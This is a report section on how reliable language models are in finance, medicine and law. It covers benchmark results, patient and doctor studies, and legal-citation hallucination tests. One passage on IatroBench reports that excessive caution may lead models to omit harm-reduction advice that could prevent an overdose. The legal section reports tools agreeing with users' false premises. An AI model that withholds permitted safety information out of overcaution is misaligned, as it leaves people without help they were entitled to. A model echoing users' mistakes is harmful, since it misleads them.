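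Some mistakes also do far more harm than others. AA-Omniscience deducts one point for any wrong answer, whether it concerns a programming error message or a drug. If a wrong dose does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, then by the threshold formula given earlier, a model should answer only when it is more than 99% sure. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could reduce the penalty to half a point. A model that answered every question and got half of them right would then score 25 instead of 0. A smaller penalty might suit trivia, but it would make the index a worse guide for medicine.

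Finally, people who need expert advice are usually unable to check it. Checking is slow even for trained readers. In HalluHard, two postgraduate students needed around ten hours to annotate some 120 claims about research, because they first had to understand the papers. Experts also disagree. When two doctors in Feng and colleagues' study rated the same pair of answers on a five-step scale, their ratings were within one step of each other only about three quarters of the time. A patient has less time and knowledge than either group, although neither study tested patients.

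### Whether the field itself makes a difference

AA-Omniscience supports separate testing, because no model led in all six of its fields at the launch in November 2025.

| Field | Leading model |
|---|---|
| Law | Claude 4.1 Opus |
| Software engineering | Claude 4.1 Opus |
| Humanities and social sciences | Claude 4.1 Opus |
| Business | GPT-5.1 |
| Health | Grok 4 |
| Science, engineering and mathematics | Grok 4 |

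The rankings of lower-placed models also varied by field. Grok 4 Fast came sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. Someone choosing a model for one field could therefore choose badly by relying only on the overall ranking.

The results don't show how large or lasting these differences are. With about 1,000 questions per field, a score like Claude 4.1 Opus's has a margin of error of roughly five points either way, so a narrow lead could be due to the choice of questions. The list of leaders is also out of date. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score on Jackson and colleagues' benchmark, at 44, far above any score at launch.

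In a side experiment in HalluHard, however, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions about the arts, geography, history, research and science, and found no clear sign that hallucination depended on the field. It depended more on whether the subject was obscure or invented. Models often gave wrong answers to questions about real but little-known artworks and papers, such as a question about the dimensions of Abir Karmakar's *Surface 6*. They were more likely to abstain on invented works, such as *Fragments of the Lost Meridian* by the nonexistent Aisha K. Belmonte. Fan and colleagues suggest that a real but obscure subject leaves a few traces in the training data, enough to encourage a guess but not enough to answer correctly.

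This experiment is evidence that rarity can explain some apparent differences between fields, but it is weak evidence about medicine, law or finance, which it did not include. It compared obscure and invented items only in the arts and research, with 50 questions of each kind per field, so a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

Results on HalluHard's programming questions also suggest that models hallucinate more on rarer topics within a field. GPT-5.2 without thinking invented a package or function in 22.7% of its answers about Python and in 44.0% of those about Elixir, a much less widely used language. The pattern does not always hold, since the thinking version did slightly better on R than on Python.

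Neither benchmark tests most of the difficulties described above. AA-Omniscience's questions include the details needed to narrow them to one answer, such as the court and the year in the earlier contract law question. A client asking for legal advice may not know that such details matter. A model could therefore do equally well on short questions in every field and still be less reliable in fields where it first has to ask about the jurisdiction or the patient.

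### Ways of adapting a model

Developers have tried four main ways of making a model more accurate in one field. The most expensive is to train a new model from scratch on text from that field. In 2023, Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT this way on a mixture of financial documents and general text. Microsoft trained BioGPT on biomedical research abstracts. This approach gives developers full control over the training text, but they have to start again when better general models appear. *Exploring Large Language Models for Financial Applications* (2025) describes BloombergGPT as costly and hard for outsiders to access.

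Continued pretraining of a general model on documents from the field, such as a legal publisher's collection of judgments, costs much less than training a new model from scratch, but it has the limits described earlier.

Developers can also fine-tune a model on questions with expert answers. Google's Med-PaLM 2 and the open model MedAlpaca are early medical examples. Fine-tuning can teach a model what a good clinical answer contains, but it can also make the model too confident. In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026), UltraMedical, a medical version of Llama 3.1 8B, did worse than the general version on two tests of medical jargon and was more overconfident about specialist terms. The researchers found that fine-tuning had put too much weight on the parts of the model that respond to jargon, rather than reorganising the model's knowledge. This result comes from one small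 model, so it doesn't show that fine-tuning usually backfires.

The fourth method is to retrieve documents from a curated collection, such as current guidelines or company filings. An editor can replace an outdated page the same day, but the system can still make errors when searching and reading. Developers can combine retrieval with any of the other methods.

Better prompting is sometimes enough to make a general model perform well in a specialised field. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* describes Medprompt, which selected relevant worked examples for each question, had a general model write out its reasoning, and combined the answers it gave when the multiple-choice options were shuffled. Without additional medical training, the model matched or beat medically fine-tuned models on standard tests.

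*Survey of Specialized Large Language Model* (2025) lists many models for finance, law and medicine and calls them standard tools in their industries. Wide use does not show that they are more accurate than general models. *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025) notes that conclusive evidence was still lacking that medical models consistently did better in daily clinical practice.

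### Specialised and general models compared

A fair test of medical training compares a model with the general model it was built from. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) does this as part of a comparison of 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks. Its win rate is a weighted average of how often a model beats the others. Arrows in the table lead from a general model to its medical version.

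| Model | Questions with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B → MedGemma 4B | 32.1% → 37.8% | – |
| Gemma 3 27B → MedGemma 27B | 46.1% → 50.2% | – |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking → Baichuan M3 | 60.3% → 59.8% | 51.6% → 56.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 62.4% | 63.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.3% | 47.1% |

Medical training clearly helped the two Gemma models. It helped the much larger Qwen3 only on open-ended tasks, where Baichuan M3 also beat Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.2, a general model, did better than all three medical models in both columns. So a hospital has good reason to consider a medical model if it needs a small one that runs on its own computers, but might do better with a leading general model if it is free to use any.

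Other comparisons mix the effects of specialisation and model size. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored 39.2% and the best medical model, Baichuan M3, scored 25.6%. The paper concludes that general models consistently outperform medical ones, but Baichuan M3 ranked second among models not made by OpenAI, ahead of many general ones. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) reports an average of 25.0% for four science models and 37.3% for 24 general models, and acknowledges that differences in size and training could explain the gap. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* similarly reports that most of its medical models did not beat several of the general ones, though MedGemma 27B often came second.

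The type of task also matters. In *PsychiatryBench*, MedGemma's average of 78.5% was close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 80.2%, and it was especially good at classifying specific disorders. But it scored 81.7% on writing management plans and 87.7% on sequences of related questions, while the best general models reached about 96% on such open-ended tasks. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* found that MedGemma lost only a little of Gemma's general ability. It also reports that the 4-billion-parameter version cost 1/500 as much to run as the most expensive model in the comparison.

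Two studies from June 2026 compared finished products and reached opposite conclusions. Feng and colleagues had 149 doctors compare answers from OpenEvidence, a specialised tool for doctors, with answers from three general models that could search the web. On accuracy, scored as the percentage of comparisons won minus the percentage lost, OpenEvidence scored 24.7, compared with −1.5 for Claude Opus 4.8, −2.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and −21.1 for GPT-5.5. In *Generalist Versus Specialist*, Spichak (2026) describes a study by Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone in which general models did better than both OpenEvidence and UpToDate's AI tool.

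The source of the questions may explain part of the disagreement. Feng and colleagues took theirs from OpenEvidence's own users, and they say Oermann's team took its real clinical questions from an organisation's ChatGPT system. In each study, doctors had written the questions for the kind of product that won. When Feng and colleagues used questions from HealthBench, an independent test, OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy shrank to 14.1.

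Both studies have other weaknesses. OpenEvidence ran Feng and colleagues' survey, and only 1.2% of the 12,000 doctors it emailed completed it. Oermann's team had 12 doctors grade answers to 100 real questions but relied on AI judges for another 500 questions, some of which the general models may have seen in training. OpenEvidence also alleges an undisclosed conflict of interest, but Oermann stands by the study and its disclosures. The two studies do not establish that either kind of product is more accurate overall.

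### Finance as a worked case

Many errors in finance involve a real figure used for the wrong purpose. Suppose a company reports revenue of 4,800 for fiscal 2024, in a table headed "in millions of dollars". The next year it sells a division and removes that division's sales from its earlier results. Its 2025 report gives revenue of 5,120 for fiscal 2025, a restated 4,640 for fiscal 2024 and 4,200 for fiscal 2023. An analyst asks for revenue in fiscal 2025 and its growth over the previous year.

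| Figures the model uses | Answer | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 5,120 and 4,640, in millions | $5.12 billion, up 10.3% | None |
| 5,120 and 4,800, in millions | $5.12 billion, up 6.7% | Missed the restatement |
| 5,120 and 4,200, in millions | $5.12 billion, up 21.9% | Compared with the wrong year |
| 5,120 and 4,640, read as thousands | $5.12 million, up 10.3% | Wrong unit |

All these numbers appear in genuine filings, so a check that only looks for each number in the filings would accept every answer. The restatement error is the hardest to catch because a search for "fiscal 2024 revenue" may well return the 2024 report, and news stories from that year would match the old figure. The system can easily lose the unit if it stores a table row without its heading, and checking the growth rate would not reveal the mistake because the rate is the same in millions and thousands.

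Evidence from real financial documents fits this example. *LooGLE v2* (2025) reports that leading commercial models were good at extracting a single figure but struggled to combine information from several filings or follow changes over time. Some open models could not extract the figures but still scored points on comparison questions, mainly by guessing among a few options. Finance-Llama3-8B, a specialised model, scored zero on all three finance tasks. Guessing should have earned it some points, so its replies may have been unusable for reasons unrelated to financial knowledge.

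A system can address the errors in the table directly by storing each number with its company, period, unit and filing date, searching for later filings that revise it, and calculating the growth rate with software. Supporters of specialised models argue, as *Exploring Large Language Models for Financial Applications* does, that general ones may misunderstand words such as "yield" and "derivative", but knowing the vocabulary would not prevent any of these errors.

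Tests need to match the task closely. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers several finance benchmarks separately, including TaxEval and CorpFin. Artificial Analysis publishes a finance and accounting index that combines skills including financial knowledge, mathematical reasoning and the analysis of long documents. A good score on such an index doesn't show that a model would notice that a company has restated its accounts, so a firm that depends on company filings should test that directly.

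The latest figure is not always the right one. If a lawyer asks what the company told investors in 2024, the correct answer is 4,800 million dollars, even though the company later restated that figure.

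## Factual reliability in medicine

A statement that is true in one setting can harm a patient who applies it in another. *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet and read on ChatGPT that bromide can replace it. Bromide can replace chloride in some chemical products, but not in food. The man ate sodium bromide instead of table salt for three months, then arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, compared with a normal maximum of 7.3, and he spent three weeks in hospital.

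Doses also depend on the patient. The kidneys clear metformin, a common diabetes drug, from the body, so the safe maximum depends on kidney function. Doctors judge this by the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), an estimate of how much fluid the kidneys filter each minute. In Europe, the maximum is 2,000 mg a day at an eGFR of 45 to 59 and 1,000 mg at 30 to 44, and patients below 30 should not take the drug. Until 2016, European labels excluded all patients below 60.

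A model needs a person's latest kidney function result and the current drug label to say how much metformin they can take. It should also warn that patients may have to pause the drug if vomiting or diarrhoea dehydrates them, and that laboured breathing needs emergency care.

### Why examination scores stopped being informative

Early evidence of models' medical ability came from licensing exams. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), Nori and colleagues reported that GPT-4, with no special medical training, beat the pass mark of the US Medical Licensing Examination (roughly 60%) by more than 20 points. Leading models now answer almost every question on such exams correctly, so the scores barely distinguish them.

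Exam questions also help the model by stating the relevant symptoms and test results in medical language and usually listing the possible answers. A patient at home may not know which symptom matters, and must decide how to act on the reply. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much of a model's knowledge is lost by the time a patient makes a decision.

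### What members of the public get from a chatbot

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right level of care for each, choosing from five options that ranged from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions a patient should consider.

The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each person handled up to two scenarios, for 600 responses per group. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

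| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

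Chatbot users were less likely than the control group to name a relevant condition; the control group's odds of doing so were 1.76 times theirs. All four groups were about equally good at choosing the level of care, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

The first difficulty was that participants often described the medical problem incompletely. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant supplied more later. Small differences in wording could also change the chatbot's advice. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

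The second loss occurred when participants chose among the suggestions. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were relevant. In the participants' final lists, 38.7% of conditions were relevant, which is only slightly better, so participants had mostly failed to pick out the relevant suggestions.

The gap between models and people is probably somewhat smaller than the table suggests. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, which favours answers that name more conditions, and participants named only 1.33 on average. Better communication would not have prevented every error, because the models on their own chose the wrong level of care in over 40% of cases.

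The researchers also tested whether two cheaper methods could have predicted these results. They first scored the models on 236 licensing-exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. The researchers then had GPT-4o play the patients. These simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both better than real people. Their scores were only weakly related to real users' choices of care and unrelated to which conditions real users identified.

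The participants only imagined being ill, and they used models from 2024. Newer models may ask better questions, but their higher benchmark scores are not evidence that their users do better, since the older models already scored high.

### HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, replaces exam questions with 5,000 realistic health conversations. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 doctors with experience in 60 countries helped develop it. Across the conversations, they wrote about 48,000 criteria for judging the next reply. For a message about chest pain, one criterion might reward advice to call an ambulance and another might deduct points for suggesting an antacid. A reply's score is the points it earns divided by the maximum available.

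GPT-4.1 marks the replies. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the model agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other. This suggests that it marks individual criteria reliably, but a reply can earn most of the available points and still miss the most important one. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* also reports that worst-case scores were a third lower than average scores.

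Long replies can satisfy more criteria, so OpenAI now adjusts for length. On HealthBench Professional, a newer set for clinicians' questions, a reply loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.2 before the adjustment with replies averaging 3,185 characters, so it lost

$$\frac{3185-2000}{500} \times 1.47 \approx 3.5$$

points and ended at 64.7. This is the corrected figure in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which replaced the 63.4 that OpenAI gave at the model's launch. The other scores in the table come from the same two documents.

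| Model | HealthBench Professional, adjusted for length |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.8 |

OpenAI wrote the benchmark, ran all these tests and used one of its own models, GPT-5.4, to grade the Claude models. On the other hand, it deliberately chose questions that its own recent models found difficult, which should put those models at a disadvantage. The tested models date from September 2026 or earlier, before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

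Scores depend on which conversations and criteria are used, so a score of 64.7 does not mean that 35% of the replies were wrong. The same model scored 58.3 on the original HealthBench, 36.6 on its hardest 1,000 conversations and 95.5 on a version limited to criteria that doctors broadly agreed on. OpenAI believes the original test is approaching a "noise ceiling", where differences between leading models no longer mean much. Four earlier models in its comparison scored between 55.8 and 57.0.

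The Professional version compares models with doctors who specialise in the relevant field and wrote their own replies with unlimited time and web access. According to the paper's abstract on Wizwand, a site that tracks AI research, GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's product for clinicians outscored these doctors. About a third of the questions came from doctors who were trying to make models fail, so the scores do not reflect performance on a normal day's questions.

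### Harm from omissions

An average score across many criteria reveals little about how often an answer could seriously injure someone. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) measured this directly in *First, do NOHARM*. They took 100 real questions that family doctors and other generalists at Stanford had sent to specialists, with details changed to protect patients. For each case they listed possible actions, such as ordering a urine culture or starting a particular antibiotic. Specialists rated how much good or harm each of the 4,249 actions would do.

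A model can fail by recommending a harmful action or by omitting a necessary one. Wu and colleagues counted an error as severe only if all three doctors who rated the action agreed that it was. The share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across 20 recent general and medical models and four clinical search tools, which retrieve medical documents before answering. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which claim-by-claim checks do not detect.

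The true rate of dangerous omissions may be lower than measured, because the automatic marker often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. A doctor reading the answer might have taken the missing step anyway. The omissions are most worrying if someone follows the answer as a complete plan.

Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of the cases, more than following any of the models' advice. This supports using a model where no specialist is available, although most patients would otherwise get a delayed appointment rather than no care at all.

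The four clinical search tools had the lowest error rates, with no significant differences between them. This result favours the specialised products in the dispute between OpenEvidence's study and Oermann's. However, all four tools retrieve documents, so their advantage may come from search rather than medical training. Every system did worse when the researchers added medically irrelevant details to a case, though the clinical tools declined less.

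Omissions also vary by subject. *IatroBench* (2026) scores the harm from omissions on a scale from 0 to 4. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.7 on ten emergency scenarios but 1.8 on nine about harm reduction (making risky behaviour less dangerous). Claude Opus averaged 0.5 and 0.7 respectively. Excessive caution may explain some of the difference, since a model that avoids discussing drug use also leaves out advice that could prevent an overdose. Most of these scores are based on a single answer per scenario, so the averages are rough.

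*No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study in which Draelos and colleagues put 222 questions from patients to Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. Between 5% and 13% of the answers were unsafe, depending on the model. GPT-4o and Llama 3 are now more than two years old, and the questions may not be typical of what people ask.

### Invented findings and planted details

*Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) defines medical hallucination as any misleading medical content that a model generates. This definition includes outdated advice and faulty reasoning as well as made-up content, so rates based on it are not comparable with those from HalluLens.

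In one experiment, models read case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and had to put events in order, interpret laboratory results and suggest diagnoses. Doctors marked the false passages in the models' answers and rated the risk of each from 0 (none) to 5 (catastrophic). One model reported that a patient had an irregular pulse on arrival at the emergency department, which the case report did not support. The error would matter because an irregular pulse can point towards a different diagnosis and treatment.

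Kim and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning and web search both reduced hallucinations, but a substantial number remained. On a separate benchmark, general models from early 2025 hallucinated less at baseline than older models, including some designed for medicine. Search helped less when a model had trouble reconciling the retrieved documents with its stored knowledge.

The false detail can also come from the user. In *Multi-model assurance analysis*, Omar and colleagues (2025) gave six models 300 short patient cases, each with one invented laboratory test, physical sign or disease. A model failed if it treated the invention as real, for example by explaining what the test result meant. Failure rates ranged from 50% to 82%. An instruction to use only clinically validated information and admit uncertainty lowered the average from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's rate from 53% to 23%.

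These cases are artificial, but the same thing could happen if a patient misremembers the name of a test or a doctor's note contains a typing error. The models date from 2025 or earlier, but PHANTOMBENCH suggests that newer ones still often explain an invented term when the question assumes that it exists.

### Whether cited sources support the answer

SourceCheckup, a system published in 2025, splits medical answers into statements and checks each one against the sources cited for it. For GPT-4o with web search, the cited sources did not support about 30% of the statements, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one such statement. Models from late 2025 show the same problem on HalluHard's medical questions.

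*When fluency outpaces provenance* recommends asking whether a source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it suits the reader's situation and intended action. For example, a 2015 metformin label exists and fully supports the statement that patients with an eGFR of 38 should not take the drug, but it fails the third test because the advice has since changed. Automatic citation checkers usually cover only the first two tests.

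### Trials with doctors and patients

Doctors seem to benefit more from AI than the public did in Bean and colleagues' study. In a second part of their work, Wu and colleagues had 101 US doctors write treatment plans for six cases each. Every doctor handled two cases without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any tools they liked. Plans were better in both conditions that allowed AI than without it, and the difference was larger for doctors who used it.

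Even so, the assisted doctors scored below leading models working alone. They exchanged only 1.8 messages with GPT-5.4 on average, and often left out appropriate steps that it had suggested. Their own plans combined with all its suggestions would have scored higher than either did separately. Members of the public had also ignored good suggestions, but doctors could describe a case properly and recognise more of the useful advice. GPT-5.4 is also much newer than GPT-4o, so the two studies cannot show how much of the difference is due to medical training.

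Google tested a chatbot with 98 real patients, who described their symptoms to it before their appointments at a Boston clinic while doctors watched every conversation. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), the doctors never had to stop a conversation on the safety grounds set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports that the chatbot's suggestions matched the eventual diagnosis in more than half of cases.

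There were no stops in 98 conversations, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The study had no comparison group, took place at one hospital and received its funding from Google's parent company. It suggests that a supervised chatbot can take a medical history safely enough to justify a larger trial, but provides little evidence about people using one without supervision.

There is some evidence that software can help people decide where to seek care. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment*, summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues in which a symptom checker reduced patients' uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of health services. Symptom checkers often guide users through fixed questions, which could prevent the gaps in information that hampered the chatbots. The result may therefore not apply to open conversation with a language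 model.

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. In OpenAI's comparison of 3,500 reviewed responses, a panel of doctors rated GPT-5.5 Instant, then available to free users, above doctors who had unlimited time and internet access. The model also missed fewer warning signs than the doctors did.

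OpenAI also reports that the share of health replies flagged for a possible factual problem fell by 71% in two months, but it does not give the starting rate. The share could have fallen from 10% to 2.9%, or from 1% to 0.29%. With billions of health messages a week, even 0.29% would mean millions of flagged replies. Ratings of written replies also do not show what patients do after reading them.

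A *Guardian* investigation found inaccurate health information in AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results, and Google removed some of the features (Çıtak, 2026).

### A drug dose in kidney disease

Suppose a patient in Europe with an eGFR of 38 takes 2,000 mg of metformin a day and asks a chatbot whether that is safe. The dose is twice the label's limit for that eGFR, so the patient should contact the prescriber promptly about reducing it. The table shows how each kind of failure might look in this case.

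| Failure | What the chatbot does | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge gap | Makes up a limit of 1,500 mg | The current label in the prompt, or abstention |
| Recall failure | Approves 2,000 mg, but gives the right limit when asked about it separately | Thinking, or a separate question about kidney limits |
| Outdated fact | Says that nobody with an eGFR below 60 can take metformin | A collection of labels without superseded versions |
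| Missing patient detail | Approves 2,000 mg when the patient has not mentioned kidney disease | A required question about kidney function |
| Search error | Uses a page about adults with healthy kidneys | A new search that includes the eGFR |
| Misread document | Takes 2,000 mg from the row for an eGFR of 45 to 59 | A check of the claim against the right row |
| Planted false detail | Accepts a normal "renal tolerance index", which does not exist, as proof of safety | A check that the test exists |
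| Omission | Gives the right limit but no advice about vomiting or diarrhoea | A checklist based on the guideline |
| Wrong urgency | Suggests a routine appointment to a patient who is struggling to breathe | A check for emergency symptoms before any dosing advice |
| Failed communication | Buries the right limit in a long reply, and the patient keeps taking 2,000 mg | Tests with real users, and replies that begin with what to do |

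Checking each claim separately would catch an invented limit or a misread table row. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* applies this method to medical answers based on retrieved documents, so that a system can trace and correct each claim. The method would not catch errors that come from outdated documents, or warnings that the answer omits.

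*Guideline-Incorporated Large Language Model-Driven Evaluation of Medical Records Using MedCheckLLM* describes a system that checks medical records against lists of what a guideline requires. The guidelines stay outside the model, and human experts choose which one applies, because the model was poor at suggesting the right one. A public chatbot has no expert to make that choice, and it has to ask for any relevant information the patient hasn't mentioned, such as a kidney result.

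## Factual reliability in law

A lawyer can rely on an earlier court decision only if it exists, says what the lawyer claims, comes from a court whose rulings count in the case at hand, and is still in force. In common-law systems such as those of England and the United States, a higher court's decisions bind the courts below it, and the higher court can later overrule its own decisions.

Suppose a client in California asks whether the police may search a car without a warrant to find identification that the driver failed to produce. The California Supreme Court allowed limited searches of this kind in *In re Arturo D.* (2002) but overruled that decision in *People v. Lopez* (2019). A language model's answer that cites a case could be wrong in several ways, such as by presenting *Arturo D.* as current law.

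| Answer | Error | What is true of the cited case |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes", citing a decision that no court issued | Invented case | Nothing |
| "Yes", citing *Lopez* | Real case that does not support the claim | It exists and is in force |
| "Yes", citing *Arturo D.* | Overruled case | It exists and says what the answer claims |
| "No", citing *Lopez* as binding on a court in Texas | Case from the wrong court | It exists, is in force and says what the answer claims |

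Looking up the case name exposes only the first error. Studies of legal AI often count all four errors as hallucinations, so their hallucination rates cannot be compared with those from benchmarks that count only fabrication.

### What general models know about case law

In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked four general models about randomly chosen US federal cases. The questions ranged from whether a case existed to what the court had decided. Hallucination rates ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. The models were more accurate on prominent cases, as one would expect if their training data contained few documents about the others. They also tended to accept false legal premises, and their confidence did not match their accuracy.

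Those models are long out of date. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight models that had each been the default in free ChatGPT. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if its reference number belonged to another case. The rate fell from about 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.23% for a version of GPT-4o from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. If errors were independent, a document with 20 citations would have a 78% chance of containing no hallucinated citations at the 1.23% rate and a 26% chance at the 6.57% rate.

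Newer models also cite more cases per document and choose less famous ones, which are harder to check. The choice of less famous cases doesn't alone explain the rise, because GPT-4o cited the least famous cases. The tasks imitated filings that had got people into trouble in court, so the rates may be higher than for ordinary legal writing.

Models do far worse when they cannot choose which cases to cite. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested 21 models on recovering particular citations without documents. On the tasks that depended most on recall, 20 of the models gave a specific but wrong or poorly matching answer more than 94% of the time. Larger models and those with legal training did only slightly better.

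### A test of legal research products

Legal publishers offered document retrieval as the solution to hallucination. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero" in Westlaw's research tool. Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested such claims in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), which appeared in a journal in 2025.

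The researchers preregistered their 202 questions, which means that they put them on record before running the test. They therefore could not pick out the questions that the products happened to get wrong. The questions fell into four groups:

- 80 were general research questions, including some from bar examination courses.
- 70 depended on a place or date, for example because courts disagreed or the law had changed.
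- 22 had a false premise, such as that someone could commit theft by absorbing sunlight bound for a neighbour's solar panels.
- 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.

Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research searched large collections of cases and statutes. The third product, Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI, searched only guidance written by the company's own lawyers. The study also tested GPT-4 without giving it any documents.

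The researchers graded every answer by hand. An answer was incorrect if it contained any false information. A correct answer was "grounded" if its citations supported its main points, "misgrounded" if they did not, and "ungrounded" if it had none. They counted incorrect and misgrounded answers as hallucinations, and refusals and ungrounded answers as incomplete.

"Grounded" has a stricter meaning here than elsewhere in research on language models. An answer that faithfully reports a decision from the wrong state is misgrounded, because that decision is not the governing law.

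The last column of the table, calculated from the published rates, leaves out incomplete answers.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's hallucination rate only because it so often failed to give a complete answer. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so Westlaw's had more chances to include a mistake. With about 200 questions, each rate has a margin of error of five to seven percentage points, so the gap between the Lexis+ AI and Westlaw rates is too large to be explained by chance.

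GPT-4 hallucinated more often than any of the products, so retrieval probably helped. But the comparison somewhat favours the products, because the researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary.

A second grader independently graded 48 of the answers and agreed with the first grade on 85.4% of them. Even careful grades can become outdated, so a legal benchmark needs a date for every reference answer. The researchers marked Ask Practical Law AI wrong for saying that the law in the Fifth Circuit, a group of southern states, could bar people under domestic-violence restraining orders from buying guns. The federal appeals court there had ruled otherwise, but the Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *United States v. Rahimi* in June 2024, about two months after the test.

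### The vendors' objections

The first version of the Stanford study, from May 2024, did not include Westlaw's research tool. Thomson Reuters objected, in a statement reproduced by infoDOCKET, that Ask Practical Law AI was not meant for research into cases and statutes. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) added that the researchers had quoted the "nearly zero" claim, which was about the Westlaw tool, without testing that tool.

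Magesh and colleagues replied that Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access to that tool. The company granted access after the first results came out, and the researchers added the tool to the study. The tool hallucinated about twice as often as the other two products.

Thomson Reuters then said that its own tests, based on how customers used the tool, showed about 90% accuracy. It suggested that the study had included kinds of questions that the tool rarely or never received, though only the vendors know what lawyers normally ask. According to the study, its questions were deliberately difficult and its rates do not estimate how often lawyers get wrong answers in daily use.

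Both figures could be right, since they come from different questions and possibly different standards of accuracy. The objection is a good reason not to apply the 33% to everyday research. It does not justify the claim that retrieval had nearly eliminated hallucinations, because bar examination questions and disagreements between courts are normal subjects of legal research. The company also did not publish its questions or grades, so outsiders could not check the 90%.

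LexisNexis' *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* (2024) advertised an accuracy more than three times that of Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI, which has a much smaller library. LexisNexis released a new version of its tool after the test and promised "not perfection", only that linked citations would be free of hallucination. A working link rules out an invented case, but the linked case may still have been overruled or fail to support the answer.

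### Why a real database does not prevent misreading

Magesh and colleagues compared each product's wrong answers with the documents it had retrieved and identified likely causes. An answer could have more than one cause.

| Cause of hallucinated answers | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source did not apply, for example because of its court or date | 38% | 23% | 34% |
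| Faulty reasoning from the source | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreeing with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Similar words can have unrelated legal meanings, so a search can return the wrong source. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI used a source on "moral turpitude", a different concept. In another test, it named a real case as a notable opinion by the fictional Judge Luther A. Wilgarten. The search may have found the case because it involved someone called William Luther.

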